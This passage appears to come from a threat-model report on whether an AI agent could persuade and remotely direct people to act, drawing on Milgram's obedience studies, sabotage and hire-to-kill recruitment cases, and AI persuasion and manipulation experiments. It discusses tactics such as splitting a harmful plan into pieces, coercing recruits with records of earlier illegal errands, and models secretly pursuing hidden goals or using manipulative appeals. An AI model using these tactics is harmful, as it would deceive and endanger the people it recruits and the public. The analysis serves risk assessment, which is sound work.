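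If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Five men stopped at 300 volts, none earlier, and nine more stopped at slightly higher levels. The other 26 of the 40, or 65%, continued to the last switch. Milgram had described the procedure to psychology students, who predicted that about 1% would go that far.

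Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them and found that 44% of the 740 participants went to the end.

| Version | Gave the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Experimenter in the room, learner audible through the wall | 25 of 40 (63%) |
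| Experimenter left, with recorded instructions for the participant | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Experimenter left, with a telephone number | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 (3%) |

Some psychologists explain the obedience in Milgram's shock experiments partly by the gradual increase in voltage. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* describes one theory, that people tend to continue an activity they have begun. Each shock is only 15 volts stronger than the last, so it is hard to justify refusing one after giving the one before. The small steps may have made orders easier to follow, but few people reached the maximum without orders. Only one of the 40 participants who chose their own shock levels did so.

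People also tended to stop when the learner reacted. In the 1963 experiment, refusals began when the learner pounded on the wall. Dominic Packer (2008) examined eight versions of the experiment and found that refusals were most common at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out in most versions. A recruiter can keep each request close to the last one, but can't prevent a news report or a victim's complaint from making a recruit reconsider.

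### Orders by telephone

An AI agent resembles the experimenter in the version of Milgram's obedience study where the researcher left the room and gave orders by phone. In that version, described in JoVE's teaching text *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, obedience fell to about a third of its usual level. Milgram reported in 1965 that some participants assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. An agent that relies on its recruits' reports could easily miss this kind of refusal.

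An agent has one disadvantage compared with the experimenter, who had met each participant at a famous university before he left. But participants believed they were hurting a man who was begging them to stop, and few jobs an agent might want done are as repellent. Distance may matter much less for a task like collecting a parcel. The table also shows that almost everybody continued when another person pressed the switch, so an agent that divides a harmful plan into pieces could meet less resistance than one that asks a single person to do the worst part.

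All of this depends on experiments with known faults. Haslam and colleagues note that archival research has found troubling differences between how Milgram described his procedure and how his staff carried it out. Most versions used 40 people or fewer, so the true obedience rate for the telephone version could plausibly be from about 12% to 38%, but the gap between that version and the standard one is still too large to be explained by chance.

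Jerry Burger (2009) ran a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, to spare participants the worst of the stress. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone on to the end. In Burger's main group of 40, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79% of those who were ready to continue had gone on to the end, about 55% of the group would have finished. But Burger's experimenter was in the room, so his results don't show whether people have become more or less responsive to orders from a distance.

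### Orders or a shared purpose?

Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science, not out of blind obedience. (A different Haslam led *Meta-Milgram*.) In *Shock Treatment*, written with Kathryn Millard, they cite historical research on Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann, who believed in what they were doing and showed initiative.

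The experimenter's set phrases support their explanation. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a common purpose, while "You have no other choice" is a command, and in Burger's replication everyone who heard the command refused. Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith also asked psychologists and students to judge how strongly each of 15 versions of the experiment would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. Participants obeyed more in the versions with higher ratings. But the raters were imagining how someone else would have felt some 50 years earlier, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the participants felt.

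If Haslam and Reicher are right, an agent needs authority less than it needs a purpose that people already value, and it can explain a purpose in writing. The telephone result limits this argument. The scientific purpose was the same whether or not the experimenter was in the room, yet most people who continued to the end in his presence would presumably have stopped in his absence. Either his presence added pressure of its own, or people find it harder to identify with someone who has left the room.

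Laboratory experiments may exaggerate obedience. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had refused orders to give another person real shocks. People who volunteer for an experiment expect to follow instructions and trust that somebody has checked its safety, whereas a stranger who opens an unexpected message has not agreed to follow instructions.

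### When a robot gives the orders

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) replaced Milgram's electric shocks with a tedious task. Either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot told participants to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes, and prodded them to continue when they protested. With the human, 86% of participants continued to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) extended this work in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* and described obedience to robots as a real risk that designers should consider.

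The 2013 comparison had only 27 participants, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, nearly half of those facing the robot continued a pointless job when it asked them to, though they could have walked away. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dolinski (2023) found no such gap when they put a humanoid robot in charge of a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. About 90% of participants pressed all ten switches, the same share as with a human in charge.

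These results make it unlikely that people refuse orders simply because a machine gives them. But the robots were physically present, and a university had visibly put them in charge. An agent that sends messages would face whatever reluctance people have to obey a machine, as well as the lower obedience Milgram found when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Milgram's telephone version used a human experimenter and the robots were always in the room, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

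### From leaflets to violence

Field research has long described how people become activists gradually. In his 1986 paper on recruitment to Freedom Summer, McAdam argued that people seldom begin with dangerous activism. They try something safe, befriend committed activists, begin to see themselves as activists and become open to something riskier, and the process can then repeat.

Della Porta found a similar pattern among the Italian militants. One told her that becoming a terrorist was not a cold-blooded decision but a step-by-step development, through a friendship and the people the militant worked with. Della Porta also attributes much of the process to outside events, including violent clashes with the police and competition between militant groups. Once members went underground, they depended on one another for money, shelter and news, and heard few other opinions.

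Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2008) call one route into political violence the "slippery slope", and cite Milgram's experiment as evidence for it. It is one of a dozen mechanisms they list, along with others such as personal grievance, love for someone already involved, and competition with the state. In later work they draw separate pyramids for opinion and action, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them and some people act without holding extreme opinions first. They stress that people don't have to move up a pyramid one level at a time, and can skip levels or stay at one for life.

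Most people who make a small commitment don't go on to make a larger one. Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich (2014) studied more than a million people who had joined a Facebook campaign about the killings in Darfur. Joining took a click, and the campaign then asked members to recruit others and give money. About 72% never recruited anybody, and 99.8% never gave anything through the site. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether joining made people slightly more likely to give.

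Histories of extremists leave out the people who took a first step and went no further. Suppose 10,000 people hand out leaflets for a cause and one of them eventually commits an act of violence. A researcher who interviews that person will hear a convincing story of small steps, but the other 9,999 took the same first step. To learn whether the steps had any effect, the researcher would also need to know how many people turn violent without taking them.

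### Can a small favor explain a large crime?

The foot-in-the-door effect is too small to explain on its own how people come to commit violence. Ferguson and colleagues' estimate implies that a small first request multiplies the odds that someone accepts the next one by about 2.2. If someone's initial odds of joining a violent act were 1 in 10,000, one such effect would raise them to about 2 in 10,000. About 12 in a row, each at full strength, would bring the odds to even. The experiments measured only one step, with prosocial requests and within one session, so they give no reason to expect the effect to build up like this.

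The main additional influences in the field cases are companions and penalties for leaving. An agent can't easily supply companions, but penalties may be easier. A recruit's first illegal errand creates a record, and the agent that assigned it holds a copy. The agent can then use the record to threaten the recruit, and this coercion doesn't depend on any change in how recruits see themselves.

Authorities can make it easier for people to leave. During the 1980s Italy reduced the sentences of militants who cooperated with investigators or renounced violence, and hundreds accepted the offer. The laws weren't the only reason the armed groups declined, since the decline had already begun. But a person who discovers that an errand was part of a crime is more likely to report it if doing so would reduce their penalty.

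## How human recruiters have directed strangers from a distance

Some human recruiters never meet the people who act for them. Those people see only text on a screen, as they would with an AI agent. These cases give a rough idea of what anyone can get done this way, from finding balloons in a public contest to arson and murder.

### Ten red balloons

In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at secret locations around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after signing up almost 4,400 people in the roughly 36 hours before the start.

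*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) credits this largely to the team's payment rule. The team set aside up to $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who recruited the finder $1,000, the person who recruited that recruiter $500, and so on.

Suppose Olga joins through the team's website and tells Pete, who tells Rosa, who tells Sam, and Sam spots a balloon. Sam gets $2,000, Rosa $1,000, Pete $500 and Olga $250, which adds up to $3,750 and leaves $250 of the $4,000 set aside for each balloon. If somebody had recruited Olga, that person would get $125, half of what was left. Each further recruiter would also get half of the remainder, so the total never reaches $4,000. A chain of r people costs $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r). Ten balloons at $4,000 each add up to the $40,000 prize, so if the team won, it could pay everyone without using its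 own money.

An ordinary reward gives people a reason to keep a search to themselves, because each new searcher is a competitor. The MIT rule gives them a reason to tell others. Suppose three people are looking for a balloon, one of the searchers is certain to find it, and all have the same chance. Two of them, Ana and Bo, each have a friend they could tell. If both keep quiet, each can expect a third of $2,000, or about $667. If only Ana tells her friend, there are four searchers. She then has a one-in-four chance of $2,000 for finding the balloon and a one-in-four chance of $1,000 if her friend finds it, so she can expect $750, while Bo can expect only $500. If Bo tells his friend too, he and Ana can each expect $600. Each therefore does better by telling a friend, whatever the other does, and the team gets five searchers instead of three, although Ana and Bo would both have been slightly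 better off if neither had told anyone.

Pickard and colleagues prove that the same logic holds in large networks, as long as no single person can expect to recruit more than half of everybody. The proof doesn't cover complex contagions, where people act only after hearing from several sources, so the rule suits requests that people will accept from a single source, such as watching for a balloon. The rule also gives people a reason to tell acquaintances about the search who are unlikely to succeed themselves but may know somebody who will. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) describes a later attempt to use the rule this way to find people with good ideas for an innovation contest.

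Even with this incentive, each recruit brought in only 0.8 others on average, so every chain tended to die out. At that rate, each person who joined directly would account for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 members, including themselves. The team had 845 people who joined this way, which gives a total of about 4,200, close to the actual number. In an earlier study of newsletter subscriptions, each person who passed on the offer brought in an average of 0.26 new subscribers. At that rate, the same 845 people would have produced a group of about 1,100.

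The payment rule probably helped a lot, but the MIT team still needed hundreds of people to join without a friend's invitation. The contest had plenty of publicity, and DARPA estimated that about 350,000 people either searched or knew about it and were willing to report a balloon. An AI agent could easily copy the payment rule, but it would have more trouble getting the same publicity or the trust that comes with MIT's name.

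### False reports and saboteurs

Many people sent in false sightings. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues recall in *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020) that the team inspected the photographs by hand and compared each sender's internet address with the balloon's supposed location. For example, a report of a balloon in Texas sent from a computer in Oregon would have looked suspicious. An agent could make the same checks, but photographs are weaker evidence now that software can produce a convincing picture of a balloon anywhere.

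The payment rule also left room for cheating. If Sam had invented a second person, claimed to have recruited him and reported the balloon in his name, Sam would have collected both the $2,000 and the $1,000, and Rosa would have got only $500. The team's total cost would still have been below $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful fraud of this kind, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of it.

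In 2012 the US State Department sponsored a harder search, the Tag Challenge. Teams had 12 hours to find and photograph five people in five cities in the United States and Europe, with only a mug shot of each. The winning team, which included a veteran of the MIT group, found three of the five. Opponents sabotaged the team's platform and impersonated the team on social media. *Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013) estimates that in the most urgent period about one in three messages went to people the sender had picked out as likely to help, and the rest were general broadcasts. So even under time pressure, people made some use of what they knew about their friends, and a remote recruiter doesn't have that knowledge.

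Rutherford and colleagues list eight other contests of this kind, several of which failed or only partly succeeded. Three of them showed that social media needed help from the mass media. Political division hindered another, which asked people in all 50 American states to contact their representatives. In the researchers' simulation of such an appeal spreading from Democrats in Massachusetts, greater division made every state harder to reach, Republican ones most of all.

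Everyone in these searches knew the goal, and taking part was legal and required little of them. Recruiters looking for saboteurs ask for much more, and many hide who they are.

### Saboteurs paid by message

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian officers. In an interview for *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), a former Czech intelligence official said Russia now relies more on outsiders it finds through social media, many of whom don't know who they are working for. Russia denies the accusations.

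The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC have counted 151 acts and plots in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 that they link to Russia. According to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), 172 people were involved, and about 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Many were refugees, unemployed or in debt, and 44 had a criminal record. Eleven were under 18, the youngest 16, and these young recruits often did not know who the real client was.

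Money was the most important motive, and even most of the 26 people who clearly supported the Kremlin were willing to take it. About half of the 172 traveled to another country for the job, usually for a few hundred euros. Committed supporters often got several thousand, arguably because they would attempt more ambitious attacks. Recruits often began with a simple task for very little money, then got bigger tasks and higher pay. Doing the early tasks may have made them more willing to take on bigger ones, an effect called commitment escalation, but the higher pay could also explain why they continued.

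The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) reconstructs one case in detail. On 20 March 2024, three young men drove to an industrial estate in east London and set fire to warehouses from which businesses sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The fire did about £1.3 million of damage but hurt nobody. The order came from the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary organization, and reached Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester who was about 20, through his online contacts. It then passed along a chain much like the ones in the balloon contest.

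| Person | Who brought him in | Knew the purpose beforehand | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Online contacts from Wagner | Yes | 17 years |
| Jake Reeves | Earl | No | 12 years |
| Nii Mensah | Reeves, whom he knew from college | No | 10 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Mensah | No | 9 years 10 months |
| Ugnius Asmena | Mensah | No | 8 years |

The sentences of Earl and Reeves, which Tobin reported for Reuters, also cover other offenses, and Rose's includes ten months for carrying a knife.

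Wagner's contacts dealt only with Earl. They didn't have to persuade the men who set the fire, because Reeves asked a friend, who asked others. Earl also seems to have needed little persuasion. He had joined a Wagner chat channel himself in 2023, and the judge found that his main motive was greed, though his lawyers presented him as a lonely young man whom the Russians had groomed. Another channel, with more than 500,000 subscribers, published at least eight appeals for recruits in Europe. A recruiter with an audience that large can wait for the few who are already willing.

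Reeves had offered Mensah £20,000. Wagner's contacts complained that the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee, and the arsonists never received what they had been promised, according to the radio station LBC. Even after learning who was behind the requests, Reeves asked Mensah about a second attack, in central London, and Mensah was willing to consider more work. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, before anyone carried out the second plan.

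### A handler who wanted publicity

In May 2025 a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, Roman Lavrynovych, set fire to a car and two homes linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. His Russian-speaking handler, known only as "El Money", had first paid him to put up anti-Islam posters and graffiti, as Burrows (2026) recounts in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer*. Lavrynovych told the court that the handler then offered larger sums for the fires and threatened him with consequences if he refused.

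The fires caused no major damage, though smoke filled a house where Starmer's sister-in-law was staying with her family. The handler, El Money, wanted publicity and got very little. One of the videos Lavrynovych made as proof lasted only seconds, and another, filmed in the dark, mostly recorded the sound of matches. El Money complained to him that no articles had appeared. Shortly before the arrest, El Money was still promising to pay him, but never did.

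The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) record that a jury convicted Lavrynovych and an accomplice, Stanislav Carpiuc, of conspiracy to commit arson. Lavrynovych got seven years and Carpiuc got two, according to AP's *2 men sentenced to prison for arson* (2026). Nobody has caught El Money. The police officer who first oversaw the case told Burrows that the handler was probably in Russia and worked much as Russian intelligence does, but the police had no evidence that a state was behind the plot.

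It is hard to say how often such jobs fail. ICCT and GLOBSEC's first report, *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, counted 110 acts. Of these, 89 succeeded and authorities foiled 21, a failure rate of 19%. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because a recruit who takes a small advance and disappears leaves no act to count. In Lithuania in September 2024, two pairs of recruits tried to burn the same manufacturer's equipment, and the second pair failed to set it alight. The organizers sent another person to assess the damage.

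### Teenagers hired to kill

Criminal gangs use a similar arrangement to carry out assaults and murders. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, explains that it often involves young people who follow online instructions to attack someone for a fee. Europol set up a police task force against the practice in April 2025. Sweden leads the task force, and its other members include Denmark, Norway and Finland.

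One evening in March 2025, a teenage boy shot dead a 16-year-old who had just left a gym in Stockholm with friends. Swedish investigators concluded that somebody had recruited the shooter to kill, according to *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026). The victim apparently had no part in any conflict, and detectives told his mother that he was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time. Officials told the reporters that gangs approach children as young as 13 on gaming sites and messaging apps.

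The person who orders an attack is usually in a different country from the target and leaves a separate recruiter to find the attacker, according to Europol's analysis in ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People*. This distance gives limited protection from arrest. Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'* reports that a task force arrested 193 people in its first six months: 63 for carrying out or planning violence, 40 for helping, 84 for recruiting and six for ordering attacks. Nearly half of those arrested were therefore accused of recruiting attackers or ordering attacks.

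The total reached 280 arrests after a year, according to AP's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). Police have also followed suspects abroad, arresting five alleged organizers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France in August and September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). El Money was probably safer because Russia is unlikely to extradite anyone, not just because he was far away.

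### People who did not know what they were doing

The London arsonists knew they were committing a crime, though they didn't know for whom. A recruiter can also get help from people who believe they are doing nothing wrong. On 13 February 2017, two women wiped a liquid on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's international airport. The liquid was the nerve agent VX, and he died before reaching a hospital.

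The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a television or internet show. Men posing as producers had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers. If this is true, the recruiters didn't need to persuade the women to do anything worse, because the women thought the killing was another prank.

The court never established what the women knew. Malaysian prosecutors tried both for murder, but in 2019 they dropped the charge against Aisyah and accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser offense. Both women soon went home. Four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the killing. The case is only partly a model for an AI agent, because the supposed producers had met the women in person. An agent would have to convince people of its false story through messages or calls alone, and some people would want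 to meet the producer.

People help unwittingly far more often in ordinary paid work. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2021 that Premise Data, a San Francisco company, paid people around the world small sums to take photographs, answer surveys or note prices through a phone app. Its clients included businesses, aid organizations and the US military, and the people doing the tasks often couldn't tell who wanted the results.

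According to the Journal, the company had also proposed hiding the real purpose of some tasks. A person might count cash machines or bus stops while their phone recorded wireless signals along the route. The client only needed the person to walk the route, so careless counting would have done little harm.

Premise is probably the closest human precedent for the agent that recruits people to take ten photographs of a public notice. It needed only a clear task and a reliable way to pay its workers, who didn't have to be loyal or brave. But few harmful plans consist entirely of tasks that look so harmless, which limits how far the precedent applies.

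### The cost of staying away

Directing people by message saved these recruiters from arrest in some cases, but it gave them poor control over the work. They couldn't train a recruit on the spot or step in when something went wrong. After the warehouse fire, Earl's contact told him to get his approval in advance for the time and place of the next one. A video can prove to a distant employer that somebody did the job, but it also records the crime.

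The more capable groups in ICCT's data seem to have had closer contact with their organizers. Eleven Serbians arrested in September 2025 had carried out a series of provocations in France and Germany, reportedly after training in Serbia. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in Poland and escaped to Belarus. One of them had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the older finding that dangerous work depends on trust.

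Human recruiters also had help that an AI agent may lack. Friends did much of the recruiting in ICCT's cases, and some Ukrainian refugees were contacted by someone they had known before the war. About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. An agent could reach such groups through one member, as Wagner did through Earl. A gang can also make believable threats because people know it has members nearby who could carry them out.

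States and gangs could lose the people they used and keep operating. An AI agent can't go to prison, but the person it acts for can, and a developer or platform can shut the agent down if payments or messages link it to a single arrest.

*By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a dance teacher in Russia who recruited at least a dozen saboteurs across four countries in 2024. An agent's main advantage would be that it could keep up thousands of conversations at once, but every additional recruit is another person who might go to the police. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports the recruiter is 46% with 12 recruits and 92% with 50. This risk matters much less when the tasks are legal.

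Nearly all the known perpetrators were caught or at least identified, which probably makes recruits look less competent than they are. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that the authorities rarely identify who was responsible. Some of these incidents may be unrelated to Russia, and others may be the work of competent recruits. The known cases also leave out people who read a recruiter's message and ignored it, which makes recruiting by message look easier than it is.

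## Experiments on whether AI can move people to act

In an experiment, unlike in a study of criminal cases, researchers can count everyone who received a message and compare their actions with those of similar people who didn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies of how AI influences people, with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). But most research on AI persuasion has measured people's opinions rather than their actions.

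### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people signed real petitions after talking with an AI. The researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, in September 2025 and March 2026. They registered their main analyses in advance, so they couldn't pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

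Each participant first rated their support for one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. About four in five then had a text conversation with a leading AI model, which had instructions to get them to sign the petition and not to reveal that aim. The rest, the control group, chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

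Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition. To be counted as signing, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and press a button. The control group had the same chance to sign, so the experiments measure the effect of the conversation beyond that of simply being asked.

The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. That is about one extra signature for every eight conversations in the first and every five in the second. The second experiment used some newer models, but it also changed the instructions and some of the petitions, so the higher figure doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive.

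Each extra signature took five seven-minute conversations, or about 35 minutes. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so that time cost about £7, while running the AI costs very little. An agent without a budget would need people to talk to it for free.

The first experiment also tested whether people would make an effort. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click raised three pence for the organization. The AI conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Clicking was the closest thing to work in these experiments, but it is a dull task, and people may be more willing to run a useful errand.

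### Why more agreement did not mean more signatures

A conversation's effect on support for the petition was only weakly related to its effect on signing. If people signed because the AI had changed their minds, the conversations that changed minds most should also have produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, which tested 15 versions of the conversation by combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight versions in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

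These correlations compare versions of a conversation rather than individual people, so a person's opinion may still affect whether they sign. They are also imprecise. With 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight versions the range is even wider.

Comparing different instructions to the model is more informative because the comparison includes thousands of people. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the other instructions. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in opinion well but did not predict whether they signed.

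The most likely explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. Suppose Ruth strongly supports voting reform but has never acted on it. A conversation can't make her agree much more, but it can give her a reason to sign now. Tom opposes reform. Good arguments may move him from firm opposition to mild doubt, but he still has no reason to sign. An AI that is good at persuading people like Tom will therefore shift opinions in a survey but collect few signatures.

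This fits Klandermans's distinction between winning people over and getting sympathizers to act. An agent that could identify supporters would probably need fewer than five conversations for each extra signature, and one that wrote to people at random might need more.

### Eight ways of asking

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI one of eight strategies, most from research on human persuasion. About 1,000 people talked with the AI under each strategy.

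| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 pp |
| Concrete plans | Settle when, where and how the person would sign | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Get agreement on values, then a stated intention, then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotion, identity, anticipated regret, or the impact of one person's action | Appeal to one of these | Between +16.2 and +20.6 pp |
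| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence | +16.2 pp |

The AI compressed commitment escalation, a series of small verbal steps, into a few minutes of conversation. The gain of 20.6 percentage points is relative to people who talked about a topic like recycling, so it includes whatever any persuasive conversation would have achieved. Strategies other than giving facts about the issue averaged gains of about 20 points, so the small steps seem to have worked about as well as most other approaches, with little sign that they added anything of their own.

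The experiment also provides little evidence about the kind of escalation that would matter most to a recruiter, in which someone does increasingly demanding things over weeks. Everyone in the experiment took one small action at the end of one conversation.

With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points between two strategies. The combined strategy clearly did better than facts about the issue, but the first three could easily rank differently in another experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people may be getting them to engage, since the choice of technique made so little difference once they had.

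### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI that can collect signatures might still be worse at it than a person. A separate study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

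| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

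The researchers then tested whether the AI's advantage came from its speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

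An agent that recruits by phone or through short messages can't use most of this advantage. But even the slowed AI matched coached elite debaters, and most recruiters would do far worse. That experiment measured opinions, however, rather than actions. In the petition experiments, extra facts did not produce more signatures, so limiting an agent to short messages might weaken its ability to change people's minds more than its ability to get them to act.

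### Giving away a bonus

The project's last experiment measured action. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

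Compared with a control group, people who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was about three times as effective. The participants had this pound only because they were in the study, so they may have given it away more easily than their own money.

Much of the AI's lead came from people who gave larger amounts. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, or about one extra donor in every 17 conversations. This difference is probably more relevant to recruitment than the amount given, because an agent usually needs more people to help and can't make up for a missing person with a more generous one.

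The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar way. They normally ask for donations face to face, where a donor may find it awkward to refuse. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the canvassers from pasting in prepared answers. The result shows that an AI can beat professionals in a text chat with a stranger, but not that it could beat them on a doorstep or beat a friend who asks by text.

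### What was left months later

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the experiments on opinions answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, and the researchers could not detect a lasting effect of either conversation. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 5 pence, but the AI's original lead of nearly 15 pence had clearly shrunk.

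Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects on opinion that last for months are hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the donations. Some people may have given money because the conversation made the study's purpose obvious, and that motive would have faded too.

This matters less for one-off tasks, because a signature or a photograph of a notice still counts after the person who provided it has lost interest. An agent that needs the same people to help again next month would have to persuade them again or give them another reason to stay. The follow-up didn't include a second conversation, so it can't show whether regular contact would keep people willing to help.

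An experiment with talking animated characters provides a little evidence on repeated contact. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to one of the characters, a text chatbot or no conversation. Two months later, people who had talked with a beluga whale about packaging and the Arctic still chose more sustainable products than people who had talked with nobody. But only half the participants returned, some had talked with their character again in the meantime, and they chose products on a screen without buying anything.

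### Whether manipulation works better

An AI recruiter may use dishonest methods to persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a study of such methods with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side. A comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards.

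In one version, the model was given a hidden goal and instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it was given the same kind of hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

People had two chances to act on each topic. On policy, for example, they could offer to sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a nonprofit. The researchers had invented the nonprofits and told participants so afterwards. Talking with the AI produced detectably more action than reading the cards on only two of the six measures: interest in signing a petition, and putting a small bonus into the chosen investment. The openly manipulative instructions did not do detectably better than the milder ones on any of the six.

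These results are less striking than those from the petition experiments, partly because the comparison was harder. The control group in the petition experiments had read no arguments, whereas the cards used here were themselves written to persuade. Conversation may add only a little to a well-chosen written appeal, at least for some kinds of request.

People tended to change less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. These appeals may have put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting. Participants in India were more willing to make commitments on policy and health than those in the UK and the US, even though their beliefs strengthened less, so findings from British volunteers may not apply elsewhere.

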